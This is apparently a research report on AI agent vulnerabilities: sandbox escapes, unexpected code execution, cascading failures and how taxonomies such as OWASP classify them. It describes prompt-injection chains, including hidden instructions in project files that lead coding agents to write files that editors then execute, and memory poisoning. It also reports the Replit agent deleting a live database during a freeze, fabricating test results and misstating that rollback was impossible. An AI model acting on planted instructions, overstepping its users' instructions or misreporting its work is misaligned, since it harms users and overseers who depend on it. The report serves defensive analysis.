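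Provenance records, which are meant to help with this by documenting where and how a package was built, don't always reveal malicious code. Maher describes an npm campaign in which malicious code spread itself from package to package with "perfectly valid provenance", so anyone who checked only the records would have accepted those packages.

The AI Now Institute cites two further attacks from 2026, one on thousands of GitHub repositories and one on PyTorch Lightning, a library for training AI models. Both were real attacks on software distribution, not on agents, but they show how an attacker could deliver planted text to many agents at once. Some companies install new versions of packages automatically. If such a company told an agent to inspect each update for tampering, the inspection would expose the agent, which can run commands, to the planted text.

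### Stored objects

Programs often save their working data to a file and rebuild it later, which programmers call serialisation and deserialisation. An agent might save its memory this way between sessions. Some file formats store only values, such as numbers and text. Others let the stored data determine which code runs when the program loads the file. A programmer who uses one of these formats assumes that the file comes from the program's own earlier session. If someone else can write to the file, loading it may run their code. The model has no part in this, and the programmer could have prevented it by choosing a format that stores only values.

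Sotiropoulos includes agent deserialisation in the OWASP category of unexpected code execution, but illustrates the category with an attack on Auto-GPT that did not depend on deserialisation. There is far more evidence from ordinary software. GCVE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists 6,035 vulnerabilities linked to this weakness, including one from June 2026 in OpenAM, a system that manages logins. The danger for agents is mostly inferred from this record, because agents store a lot of data between sessions and developers build them from the same components as other software.

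### Files that leave the sandbox

A sandbox is meant to contain the damage if an agent runs a stranger's code. But a coding agent in a sandbox produces files for people and programs outside it, so the design is safe only if those programs treat the files as untrusted.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven ways across this boundary in four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three work for Pillar Security, which published the findings on 20 July. In almost every case the agent did not have to break the sandbox. The general sequence has three steps:

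1. The agent reads a hidden instruction in a project, for example in its documentation or in a bug report.
2. It writes a file in the project folder. The sandbox allows this, because writing files there is the agent's job.
3. A program outside the sandbox, such as an extension of the editor, later reads the file and runs what it specifies, with the user's own rights.

Each finding depended on a mistaken assumption about what was safe.

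| Mistaken assumption | Product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A list of forbidden operations covers every dangerous one | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| Project settings and similar files are harmless data | Cursor (three findings) | Fixed |
| Project settings and similar files are harmless data | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| A command with a harmless name is harmless | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward |
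| The agent cannot use powerful services outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Fixed |

Google classified both Antigravity reports as valid security vulnerabilities, but considered them difficult to exploit because a developer would first have to trust a malicious project or fall for another deception. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar replied, The Next Web reports, that developers who use these agents take that risk every day. Attacks on the other products also start with text that a developer has let the agent read, and the vendors fixed those flaws. Google's argument is about the likelihood of an attack, for which neither side has published figures.

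It is not obvious who should have noticed the problem, because the agent's vendor decided where the agent could write, while the makers of the editor's extensions decided which files to run. Most of these extensions predate coding agents, so their developers could reasonably expect that a person had written the project's files. Cohen and colleagues argue that vendors should track which files an agent has written so that other programs can treat them differently. Pillar's findings are demonstrations, not attacks on users, and the company sells a product that monitors this kind of handover between agents and other programs.

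The pattern is older than the July findings. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that the security company Cymulate described a similar method earlier in 2026. Auto-GPT had a version of the problem in 2023. Some users ran it in a Docker container, a kind of sandbox that packages a program with everything it needs. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-37273*, the US government's record of the flaw, malicious code inside the container could overwrite a settings file and use it to gain control of the computer outside when the user next restarted Auto-GPT. Version 0.4.3 fixed this flaw too.

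The second flaw in Semantic Kernel involved a function that copied files to the user's computer from a cloud sandbox where the framework could run an agent's code. A programmer had accidentally listed this function among the model's tools, so a malicious prompt could make the model place a harmful file where the computer would later run it. Microsoft removed the function from the list, but developers can still call it from their own code.

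In June Microsoft (2026) described a related flaw in AutoGen Studio, a program for building agents. An agent that could browse untrusted web pages could also reach privileged services on the same computer. Such services often accept requests from their own computer without further checks, on the assumption that the user or a trusted program sent them. Microsoft fixed the flaw during development, and the affected part never appeared in a release on PyPI.

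Academic researchers have published little on any of these routes. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, and about three of them (3.5%) were on code execution. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from software vendors and companies that sell security products, which choose which products to examine and which results to publish.

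### Foreign code and valid commands

An agent can wipe out a developer's files by deleting the wrong ones itself or by running a stranger's program. In the case of the 614 links, the agent wrote the script itself to do a job the user wanted, and the command was valid but its scope was disastrous. In the AI Now experiment, the program came from someone else, and the user had asked the agent to inspect the library, not to run what was in it.

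Tool misuse and foreign code require different repairs and can cause different damage. A company can reduce tool misuse by narrowing the tool's scope, asking for confirmation before a deletion or keeping a backup elsewhere. With foreign code, it first has to find out why anything executed the text at all. An agent that misuses an email tool can send bad emails until its loop stops, whereas a foreign program can use everything the account can reach and, once started, can keep running without the agent.

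Tool misuse and unexpected code execution are hard to tell apart when the agent's legitimate tool is a shell. A shell is meant to execute commands, so it hardly counts as a path that should not have been executable. Sotiropoulos classifies the Auto-GPT attack as unexpected code execution, but also writes that it used "the agent's legitimate execution capabilities". If permissions were the only test, the attack would count as tool misuse, and so would almost anything else an agent does with a shell.

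To judge whether code execution was unexpected, it helps to ask where the code came from and whether the user had agreed to run code from that source. A developer who asks an agent to run a project's tests agrees to run code that colleagues wrote. If the same developer asks for a review of an unfamiliar library, the agent has permission to read the library's code but not to execute it. Executing it would be unexpected, even though the agent uses the same shell for both requests.

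Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose hidden text leads an agent to delete old records. If the agent writes the delete command itself, no foreign code has run, so this is closer to tool misuse, although an outsider caused it. If the agent copies the command from the hidden text, the code is foreign. The agent could also delete the same records by copying part of the command and writing the rest, which falls between the two cases.

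### Is this just remote code execution under a new name?

A security engineer could object that none of this needs a new term. OWASP itself puts the abbreviation RCE after the name of its category. MITRE's *Docker escape in Auto-GPT* (2023) classifies that flaw as code injection, a category that also covers ordinary software, and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10. Microsoft compares its findings with the early days of web applications, when programmers passed untrusted input straight into database queries. It also gives familiar advice to customers who find suspicious activity, telling them to treat the machine as compromised, review it and replace the credentials that the agent could reach.

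The objection is correct for several of the routes. When a framework executes a search term, a program loads an unsafe file or an editor starts whatever a settings file names, conventional software is treating data as code, a mistake engineers have known about for decades. They can correct the software, give the flaw an identifying number and tell users which version is safe, as the vendors did for Semantic Kernel and Cursor.

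The objection is weaker where a model decides what to run. In the AI Now experiment, the shell correctly executed the command it received, and the documentation was ordinary text. The model and the classifier made an error of judgement, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. David C notes that people first reported prompt injection as a form of command execution, before it became clear that the underlying issue was more fundamental. He warns that comparing it with SQL injection can mislead defenders.

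The older term, remote code execution, can therefore mislead the people who have to respond, because they will normally look up the affected versions and install the update. For the hotel-search flaw in Semantic Kernel, that meant version 1.39.4 or later. For the attack on Claude Code and Codex, the versions in the study are only the ones the researchers tested, and The Hacker News writes that "there is no patch to wait for", so a team that uses these agents on unfamiliar code has to change what the agents may read, run or reach.

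## How does one fault spread through several agents and systems?

An agent that deletes the wrong file or runs a stranger's program may do no further damage. But other agents and programs often use what an agent produces, and they can spread its mistake to systems the agent cannot reach.

Suppose one agent at the support desk misreads a payment record and marks Ana's account as fraudulent. A refund agent reads the mark and blocks her refund, a ticket agent closes her complaints, and a nightly program copies the mark to a partner company. The fault began with one misread record and spread because three other components used the mark without checking it. If the company only corrects how the first agent reads records, Ana's tickets stay closed and the partner still has the mark. The company could also stop the spread without correcting the first agent, by having a person confirm each fraud mark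 before anything else uses it. Correcting the original error and stopping its spread are separate repairs, whether the cascade is called a vulnerability or the consequence of one.

Errors can also build up inside a single agent's task. The first agent might misread the record, look up the wrong policy as a result and then draft a letter based on both mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a wrong output from an agent working alone as an isolated error, which becomes a cascading failure when another agent accepts it as a valid input. A fault can also pass to ordinary software, such as the nightly program, or to a later session of the same agent.

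The origin of a fault can be hard to find afterwards, because the agent with the most visible error may only have passed it on. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it from the changes in each agent's work. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. This rose to 77% when they estimated how much of each agent's change came from earlier agents. They call this finding exploratory.

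### What carries a fault from one place to another

A fault spreads most directly when one agent takes another's message as fact. One agent might write that an account is "possibly fraudulent", and the next might drop "possibly" from its summary. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as an error that "gains authority each time an agent relays it". In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked one after another to estimate a probability, and the later agents committed to a confident number without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another arrangement, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A second opinion is also less useful when the agents run on the same model, because they tend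 to share the same blind spots.

Shared memory lets a fault reach an agent that never exchanged a message with the fault's source. Correcting the agent that wrote a false note to that memory does not remove the note. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the model's long-term memory and influenced its answers weeks later.

Shared credentials can spread damage by giving one agent another's authority, even if no agent acts on false information. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a powerful GitHub token leaks from one agent to another, and an attacker can then get the second agent to publish or delete a private repository.

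Automatic workflows start when a file changes, when a record appears or at a set time. The support desk's nightly program copies whatever marks it finds. It can't check whether they are correct, and nobody is present when it runs.

Retry loops repeat an action that seems to have failed. If a payment went through but the confirmation was lost, a retry makes a second payment. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated network faults in 3,600 test runs. Retries consistently reached the agents as duplicate requests, but duplicated network packets did not. Network software can recognise two copies of the same packet, whereas a second request from an agent looks like a new one. Retries can also overload a service that is already struggling, unless a limit or circuit breaker stops them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from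 systems in use, which includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

In a feedback loop, an agent's output returns to it as input. For example, one agent reports a claim, a second repeats it in a summary, and the first reads the summary as confirmation. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, call the result a false consensus and argue that it becomes harder to reverse with time. When the researchers intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a conversation, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of erroneous content. This is weak evidence for their argument, because the measure counts errors made before the correction, which would increase with any delay, and doesn't test whether agents resist correction.

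### Errors within one task

Small error rates add up when one agent works through many steps. In a simple model where each step is correct with probability *p*, all *n* steps are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. A 20-step task then succeeds about 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 36% of the time if each is 95% reliable. To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get 99.74% of its steps right.

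The model assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects them, and that a single error makes the task fail. None of these assumptions holds for real agents.

Agents complete more long tasks when they correct some of their errors. If an agent that gets 95% of its steps right also notices and repairs half of its errors, it effectively gets 97.5% right and completes about 60% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Zhou and colleagues observed a form of correction when they withheld a tool's result from agents working on web administration tasks. In one set of 110 runs, the agents later received another copy of the missing table in 82, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a second copy failed. The agents recovered because they happened to look at the table again during their work, so an agent that reads its data only once would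 not have had this chance.

Errors are also rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands a request at the start will probably make several related mistakes. When errors cluster in a few tasks, more tasks finish without any error than the formula predicts from the same average error rate. In the extreme case, an agent whose steps are 95% reliable could make all its errors in one task out of twenty and complete the other nineteen.

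The formula therefore often underestimates how many tasks succeed. It also leaves out how much harm a failure does. A mistake in a draft does little harm if somebody reads the draft, but a mistake that deletes a database can do serious harm even if the agent gets every later step right.

### Faults that multiply between systems

A second model describes a fault that passes from one system to others. Suppose each faulty output reaches *k* consumers, which may be agents or programs, and each accepts it with probability *q*. A consumer that accepts it produces one faulty output of its own. Each faulty output then leads to *kq* new ones on average, so the expected total, counting the first, is

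1 + *kq* + (*kq*)² + (*kq*)³ + … = 1/(1 − *kq*), as long as *kq* is below 1.

With three consumers and an acceptance probability of 0.3, *kq* is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. If the probability falls to 0.2, *kq* is 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5. Reducing the probability of accepting a faulty output by one third therefore reduces the expected total by three quarters. When *kq* is 1 or more, each round is expected to be at least as large as the one before, and the expected total has no limit.

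These are averages, and individual faults can vary widely. With *k* = 3 and *q* = 0.3, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three consumers reject the first faulty output and nothing spreads. Even with *q* = 0.5, where the expected total is unlimited, about 24% of faults die out by chance.

The model assumes that *k* and *q* are the same everywhere, that consumers decide independently, that nobody corrects a fault after accepting it, and that there are always new consumers to reach. Independence is doubtful when the consumers run on the same AI model. Suppose all three consumers accept together with probability 0.3 and otherwise all reject. The expected total is still 10, but 70% of faults stop before spreading. The cascades that start produce 31 faulty outputs on average, compared with about 15 when consumers decide independently. A company with identical agents would see fewer but larger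 cascades, and a short trial could easily miss them.

A system has a limited number of agents, so a false claim spreads more slowly as fewer remain that have not adopted it. Xie and colleagues built a model that accounts for this and for correction. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*. Each agent that holds the claim also passes it, with probability *β*, to each agent that reads its output and does not already hold it. If *β* is 0.37 and an agent reads the output of two others that both hold the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

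In a network where every agent reads *k* others, a rare claim grows at first if *βk* is greater than *δ*. The simpler model sets *δ* = 1, so every agent drops the claim after one round and growth requires *βk* above 1. For other networks, Xie and colleagues replace *k* with the spectral radius, a number calculated from the pattern of connections. A strict one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero because no claim returns to an agent that already passed it on, but an error can still travel to the end of the chain.

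When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to experiments with four kinds of network, *β* ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but *δ* was never above 0.025, so agents that had adopted the false claim almost never dropped it. With so little correction, a claim would spread in any network with loops even if agents had only a small chance of accepting it. The estimates come from a claim the researchers planted, so they may not hold for mistakes that agents could easily check.

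### What happened when researchers tested teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline from 1,642 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. The teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. Human experts studied 150 records to define 14 types of failure, and a language model then labelled the full set.

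Weak checking was a common problem. Agents skipped or did not complete verification in 8.2% of the records and verified incorrectly in 9.1%. In one case, a team of agents wrote a chess program that did not follow the rules of chess, but approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. In another, an agent that handled phone accounts did not tell its supervisor which format the username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the team repeatedly tried to log in until the task failed. Adding a check of the overall goal to one framework raised its success rate by 15.6%.

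These results show that reviewers in a team often miss errors, but they don't measure how far an error spreads. They also come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

#### The 17-fold figure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. It covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. It reports that errors were amplified 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a central orchestrator.

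This figure cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The single agent failed at 53.4% of its tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also derives that a team of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent if the agents work on separate parts of a task, their errors are independent, and any surviving error spoils the result. The main experiments used no more than four agents.

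According to Kim and colleagues, the 17.2 comes from analysing the text of the agents' logs and measures the extra work caused by coordination failures. They also define a ratio of failure rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. In the last column of the table, this ratio is calculated from the average success rates, which gives slightly lower values.

| Structure | How the agents work together | Tasks completed | Amplification in the logs | Failures relative to one agent |
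|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Software joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | They debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs and checks them | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator checks them, and they also talk to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

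Another reason not to treat the 17.2 figure as evidence of cascades between agents is that the independent agents never read each other's work, so they could not pass errors to one another. Their errors reached the final result because nothing checked them. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance (*p* = 0.658).

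The study does support checking. Teams in which agents or an orchestrator reviewed other agents' work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. But connecting agents also created new errors. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication.

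#### Where the error enters

Two studies from 2026 suggest that where a fault enters a system matters more than the number of agents. In one of them, Yu and colleagues planted factual errors in question-answering tasks for six kinds of agent team, using three sizes of the open model Qwen. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in material that every agent received, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in a single agent's input.

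The smaller figure is the better measure of a cascade, because only in that case did the error have to pass from one agent to another. The larger figure shows the danger of a shared source, such as a common database or memory, which can mislead every agent at once. Even teams using the largest Qwen model, which was the most accurate without planted errors, lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was wrong.

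Xie and colleagues found much more spread. They planted an outdated notice about a move to a new data source in six popular frameworks. In five of them, the notice eventually reached every agent, including in teams with a designated reviewer. In two frameworks with a central agent, a false claim reached the whole team when it started with that agent, but the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other when it started with a worker.

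Yu and colleagues checked whether the final answer was wrong, while Xie and colleagues checked whether agents repeated the claim or relied on it. Xie and colleagues also put the notice in the entry agent's system-level instructions, which an agent has more reason to trust than a message from another agent. Their result shows how far an error can spread from an authoritative source, and it probably overstates how far ordinary mistakes spread.

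#### Lost and incomplete messages

Zhou and colleagues deliberately dropped, delayed, corrupted or shortened messages between agents working on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 89.4% showed some consequence later in the work and 80.2% ended in failure. In 1,457 runs, the agents succeeded despite a recorded consequence. Both percentages include tasks that the agents would have failed anyway, and neither measures how often faults occur.

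The team's structure strongly affected how often it succeeded despite a fault. Teams in which evidence had only one route to the deciding agent succeeded in 3.3% and 3.2% of faulty runs, for the two structures of this kind. A third structure, called Flat, succeeded in 53.0% because it also had a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent. Switching to Flat rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. However, the comparison favours Flat because no faults were placed on its additional route. In tests of protective measures, recovering evidence from another route failed when the same fault affected every route.

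Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of 8,335 failures with complete records produced no immediate sign that anything was wrong. For messages with missing content, the share was 76.2%. In one run, a message to the verifying agent was readable but lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the study counted the run as a failure because the answer lacked the required support. Some of the silent failures would therefore have looked like successes to a user.

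*ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark of 1,356 test cases in which a compromised agent tries to mislead its team, concludes that how well the team resists the attack depends on the agents' roles and the rules for their interaction, as well as on how the agents are connected.

### From a GitHub issue to users' machines

In February 2026 a fault passed from a company's development systems to its users' computers. Cline makes an AI coding assistant, and developers can install its command-line version from the npm registry. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how an unauthorised party came to publish a version of that package. The chain had five stages:

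1. On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automatic workflow in which Anthropic's Claude analysed new issues on its GitHub repository. Any GitHub user could post an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.
2. The workflow had no permission to change Cline's source code. However, it shared temporary storage with another workflow that built new releases every night, so someone who ran code in the first could interfere with the second.
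3. The nightly workflow had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software.
4. On 17 February 2026, someone used one of these credentials, an npm token, to publish version 2.3.0.
5. When users installed that version, an added script also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that they had not asked for.

People had several chances to stop the fault from spreading. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January, but the company did not act until Khan published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. It replaced those for its VS Code editor extension, and nobody published an unauthorised version of that extension. For npm, Cline deleted the wrong token. It checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one, which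 still worked eight days later.

The evidence is stronger for the end of the chain than for the beginning, because the altered package was public. Cline describes what an attacker could have done through the issue workflow, but does not identify a malicious issue or say when somebody took the token. It credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes this route likely. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) gives the same time and effect for the altered package as Cline does, but in nearly the same words, so it is hardly an independent account.

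The damage was small. Cline compared the altered package with the previous release and found that the program itself was identical. It reports that nobody accessed user data, and it released a corrected version after about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations. Whoever held the token could just as easily have published a harmful program.

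Unlike the cascades in the experiments, this one involved only one language model, so no agent accepted a false claim from another. The fault could spread because two workflows shared storage, one of them held a powerful credential, and users' computers ran the package's script automatically. A reviewer who examined only the issue workflow's permissions on GitHub would have seen little danger.

The model with a fixed *k* and *q* does not describe this chain well either. At each of the early stages, the fault could spread to only one place. Publication then delivered it to thousands of computers at once, and it stopped there because the added script published nothing further. Cline now publishes without long-lived npm tokens and no longer uses the shared storage in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

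### The false alert, and other cascades nobody has seen

In OWASP's example of a cascading failure, from the January 2026 slides by Sotiropoulos, a company uses several agents to defend its network. One of them mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack, either through its own error or because somebody planted a false alert. The other agents treat the alert as authoritative and follow automatic procedures that shut down services and cut off parts of the network.

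The scenario is hypothetical. Sotiropoulos names no company, date or loss, although the same slides use real cases for some other categories. It is still plausible, since each part resembles something that researchers have produced in a laboratory. Agents do accept claims from a trusted source, and a false claim spreads furthest when it starts with a central agent. The slides also explain how cascades arise in almost the same words they use for memory poisoning, a separate category on the OWASP list.

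The studies by Cemri, Kim, Yu, Xie, Zhou and their colleagues all observed agents working on test tasks, and in the last three the researchers planted the faults. The 63 incidents in the catalogue come from real use, but they concern runaway loops and excessive costs, which can occur within a single agent. The Cline case is real and well documented, but it involved only one AI agent. None of these sources describes several deployed agents passing on a false claim until it harmed someone, and none estimates how often that might happen.

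## Are these three separate kinds of vulnerability?

Tool misuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failures each break a different assumption that companies usually make when they connect an agent to their systems. Tool misuse breaks the assumption that permitted tools are safe to use, unexpected code execution breaks the assumption that text the agent reads will not run as code, and a cascading failure breaks the assumption that a mistake in one place will stay there.

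Each failure also needs its own fix. Suppose the support desk's agent could email only the customer whose record it had just read. Ana would not receive Ben's address, but text in a ticket could still run as a command, and the nightly program could still copy a false fraud mark.

This is a good reason to keep the names separate, but they do not describe three kinds of vulnerability. They describe events, whereas a vulnerability is a weakness that exists before anything goes wrong. The weaknesses behind these events include a tool that can do more than its task requires, a route from untrusted text to a program that executes it, and a handover that nobody checks. The same weakness can contribute to different events. A powerful token let an agent delete PocketOS's database, which was tool misuse, and another let somebody publish an altered version of Cline, which was part of a cascade.

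### How other lists divide the same failures

OWASP's older list for applications built on language models separated two of the problems. Tool misuse is closest to its category of excessive agency, which covers systems with too much power to act. Unexpected code execution is closest to improper output handling, which Sotiropoulos defines as inadequate validation of a model's output before something else uses it. The hotel-search flaw in Semantic Kernel fits this definition because the framework ran a search term from the model as code. None of the ten older categories covers a fault that spreads from one agent to another.

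The older names refer to faults in a design, and the newer ones mostly refer to what an agent did. PocketOS had an excessive agency problem as soon as someone left a token with such wide permissions in a file. The tool misuse came later, when the agent found the token and used it.

OWASP also runs a project called AIVSS, which lists ten core risks of AI agents and scores the severity of individual vulnerabilities. In version 0.8, OWASP maps unexpected code execution mainly to tool misuse and keeps cascading failures as a separate category. The merger is reasonable, since a shell or a code interpreter is a tool. But within the merged category, OWASP still distinguishes an attacker's code from valid commands "with catastrophic scope", such as when an agent deletes the root directory after being asked to clear a cache.

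In December 2025 the AIVSS project asked its expert contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. They ranked access control violations first, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of agents' goals. Tool misuse was in the upper middle and cascading failures were near the bottom. According to OWASP, the contributors' comments suggest that they ranked cascades low because the harm appears only after an earlier failure, not because they considered it small. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) similarly summarises the OWASP category as "blast-radius amplification", which describes an increase in damage but not its cause.

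The survey is weak evidence for any particular order, because the average scores of the ten risks differed by no more than 31% of the full range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected, but averages can also be close together when respondents disagree. The same document lists the risks in what it calls descending order of severity, with tool misuse first and cascading failures third. This order does not match the survey.

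Academic researchers classify these failures differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, derive nine classes of failure from a review of 50 papers. Tool misuse is one class, and sandbox escape belongs to another. A third, "side-effect amplification", covers harmless actions that combine into a harmful chain, so it could include Ana's case, which this report counts as tool misuse. Chen and colleagues state that their classes are not mutually exclusive. In their example, a compromised component enables a prompt injection, which then gives the attacker more privileges.

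*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) nearly reverses the terms used here. Its example of unsafe tool use is an agent that executes code injected by an attacker. It classifies an agent that deletes active files because their names contain "old" as a case of misinterpreted instructions. It treats such cases as alignment failures, meaning that the agent did not do what its user intended.

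*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) sorts 199 incidents by root cause. When an incident report names several causes, the paper uses the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule rarely selects a cascade as the root cause, because a fault usually spreads after that decision. The category most similar to a cascade is failure escalation, in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error grows into the harm, and it contains only two incidents.

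| List | What it sorts | Tool misuse | Unexpected code execution | Cascading failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Attack techniques and failure modes | Own category | Own category | Own category |
| AIVSS | Weaknesses of a system that can be scored | Own category | Mainly under tool misuse | Own category |
| OWASP's 2025 list for language models | Risks of an application | Closest to excessive agency | Closest to improper output handling | No equivalent |
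| Chen and colleagues | Types of security failure | Own class | Partly under sandbox escape | Split between side-effect amplification and abuse of delegation |
| Syed and colleagues | Aspects of trustworthiness | Partly under misinterpreted instructions | Example of unsafe tool use | Own sub-type |
| Wang and colleagues | Causes closest to the agent's decision | Mostly wrong target or unchecked authority | Mostly untrusted instruction or component | Closest to failure escalation |

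Some lists sort failures first by whether an attacker was involved. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts tool misuse and unsafe code execution under security and unintentional failures under reliability, because different specialists deal with them. A deletion caused by a hidden instruction would therefore go under security and the PocketOS deletion under reliability, even if both agents sent the same request. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI, so accidents have no obvious place in it.

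A different argument against the three categories is that most failures have a common cause. *aiAuthZ* (2026) re-examines the eleven cases from *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week exercise with live agents, and classifies seven as failures of identity or authorisation. In these cases, an agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something no authorised person had asked for. Such a failure could lead to tool misuse, unexpected code execution or a cascade. But the paper proposes a system for checking authorisation, so its author had a reason to look for failures of this kind. Eleven cases from one exercise also cannot show what is typical.

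### How AIR assigns its codes

Two lists can divide the same failures differently without either being wrong. Applying the OWASP categories to real events is therefore a better test than comparing them with another list. Kumar and colleagues did this in AIR, their catalogue of agent failures.

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needs a source that the team retrieved and a verbatim quotation that supports it, and the team set aside 52 leads that had no such source. A campaign with thousands of victims and an accident with one victim each count as one record.

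Of these records, 451 concern software agents and carry at least one code from the OWASP Agentic Top 10. The other 36 are outside the list's scope, mostly because they involve systems that do not use generative AI. A record receives a code only if its source supports that code. AIR's rules for the three failures closely follow the definitions used so far. A record counts as tool misuse only if the agent stayed within its privileges, and unexpected code execution explicitly includes unsafe deserialisation and sandbox escapes.

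The 451 records have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Only 101 records have a single code, and the other 350 average about 2.5. Most recorded events therefore do not fit into one category.

These figures cover all ten OWASP categories, so they do not show how often tool misuse, code execution and cascades occur together. Some of the overlap follows from the definitions. If hidden text in a ticket leads an agent to email out customer records, the event counts as agent goal hijack because of how it began and as tool misuse because of what the agent did. Some overlap also comes from how the records were coded. Human curators chose at least one code for 271 records, and written rules then added any others that the evidence supported. For another 175 records, the rules alone chose the codes.

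The categories can overlap without being redundant. Investigators may attribute a car crash to both worn brakes and an icy road, which need different fixes. Two categories would be redundant if they nearly always appeared together and needed the same fix.

It is harder to know whether two people would choose the same codes. One curator made or settled the initial labels in AIR, and a second person checked every record but could see those labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement. Wang and colleagues did measure agreement on their root causes, although most of their labellers were language models. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna label 72 incidents again without showing it the earlier labels. It chose a different root cause for 17 of them, almost a quarter, although their system allows only one cause per incident. The same model had settled disagreements in the first round,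 so independent labellers might agree less often.

### Working through the Replit deletion

Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, and the incident is a useful test because several of these sources classify or explain it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent during a "code and action freeze", when nobody should change the live system. The agent still wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data, and wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

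The event meets AIR's rule for tool misuse if "privileges" means what the agent's credentials allowed, because the agent had credentials for the live database and used an ordinary command unsafely. But Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. If instructions also limit an agent's privileges, this agent exceeded them, and the event falls instead under AIR's "rogue agents" category, which includes agents that behave harmfully outside their authorised scope.

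The rule for unexpected code execution fits poorly, because running commands was part of the agent's job and no stranger's code was involved. One could argue that it applies because no command that changed the live database should have been executable during a freeze. But then any forbidden command would count as unexpected code execution, and the category would no longer separate a stranger's program from an agent's own mistake.

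The known facts don't support calling the event a cascading failure. The damage was large, but it came directly from one agent's action, and no other agent or program is known to have passed the fault on. It would have been a cascade if another system had acted on the agent's fake data.

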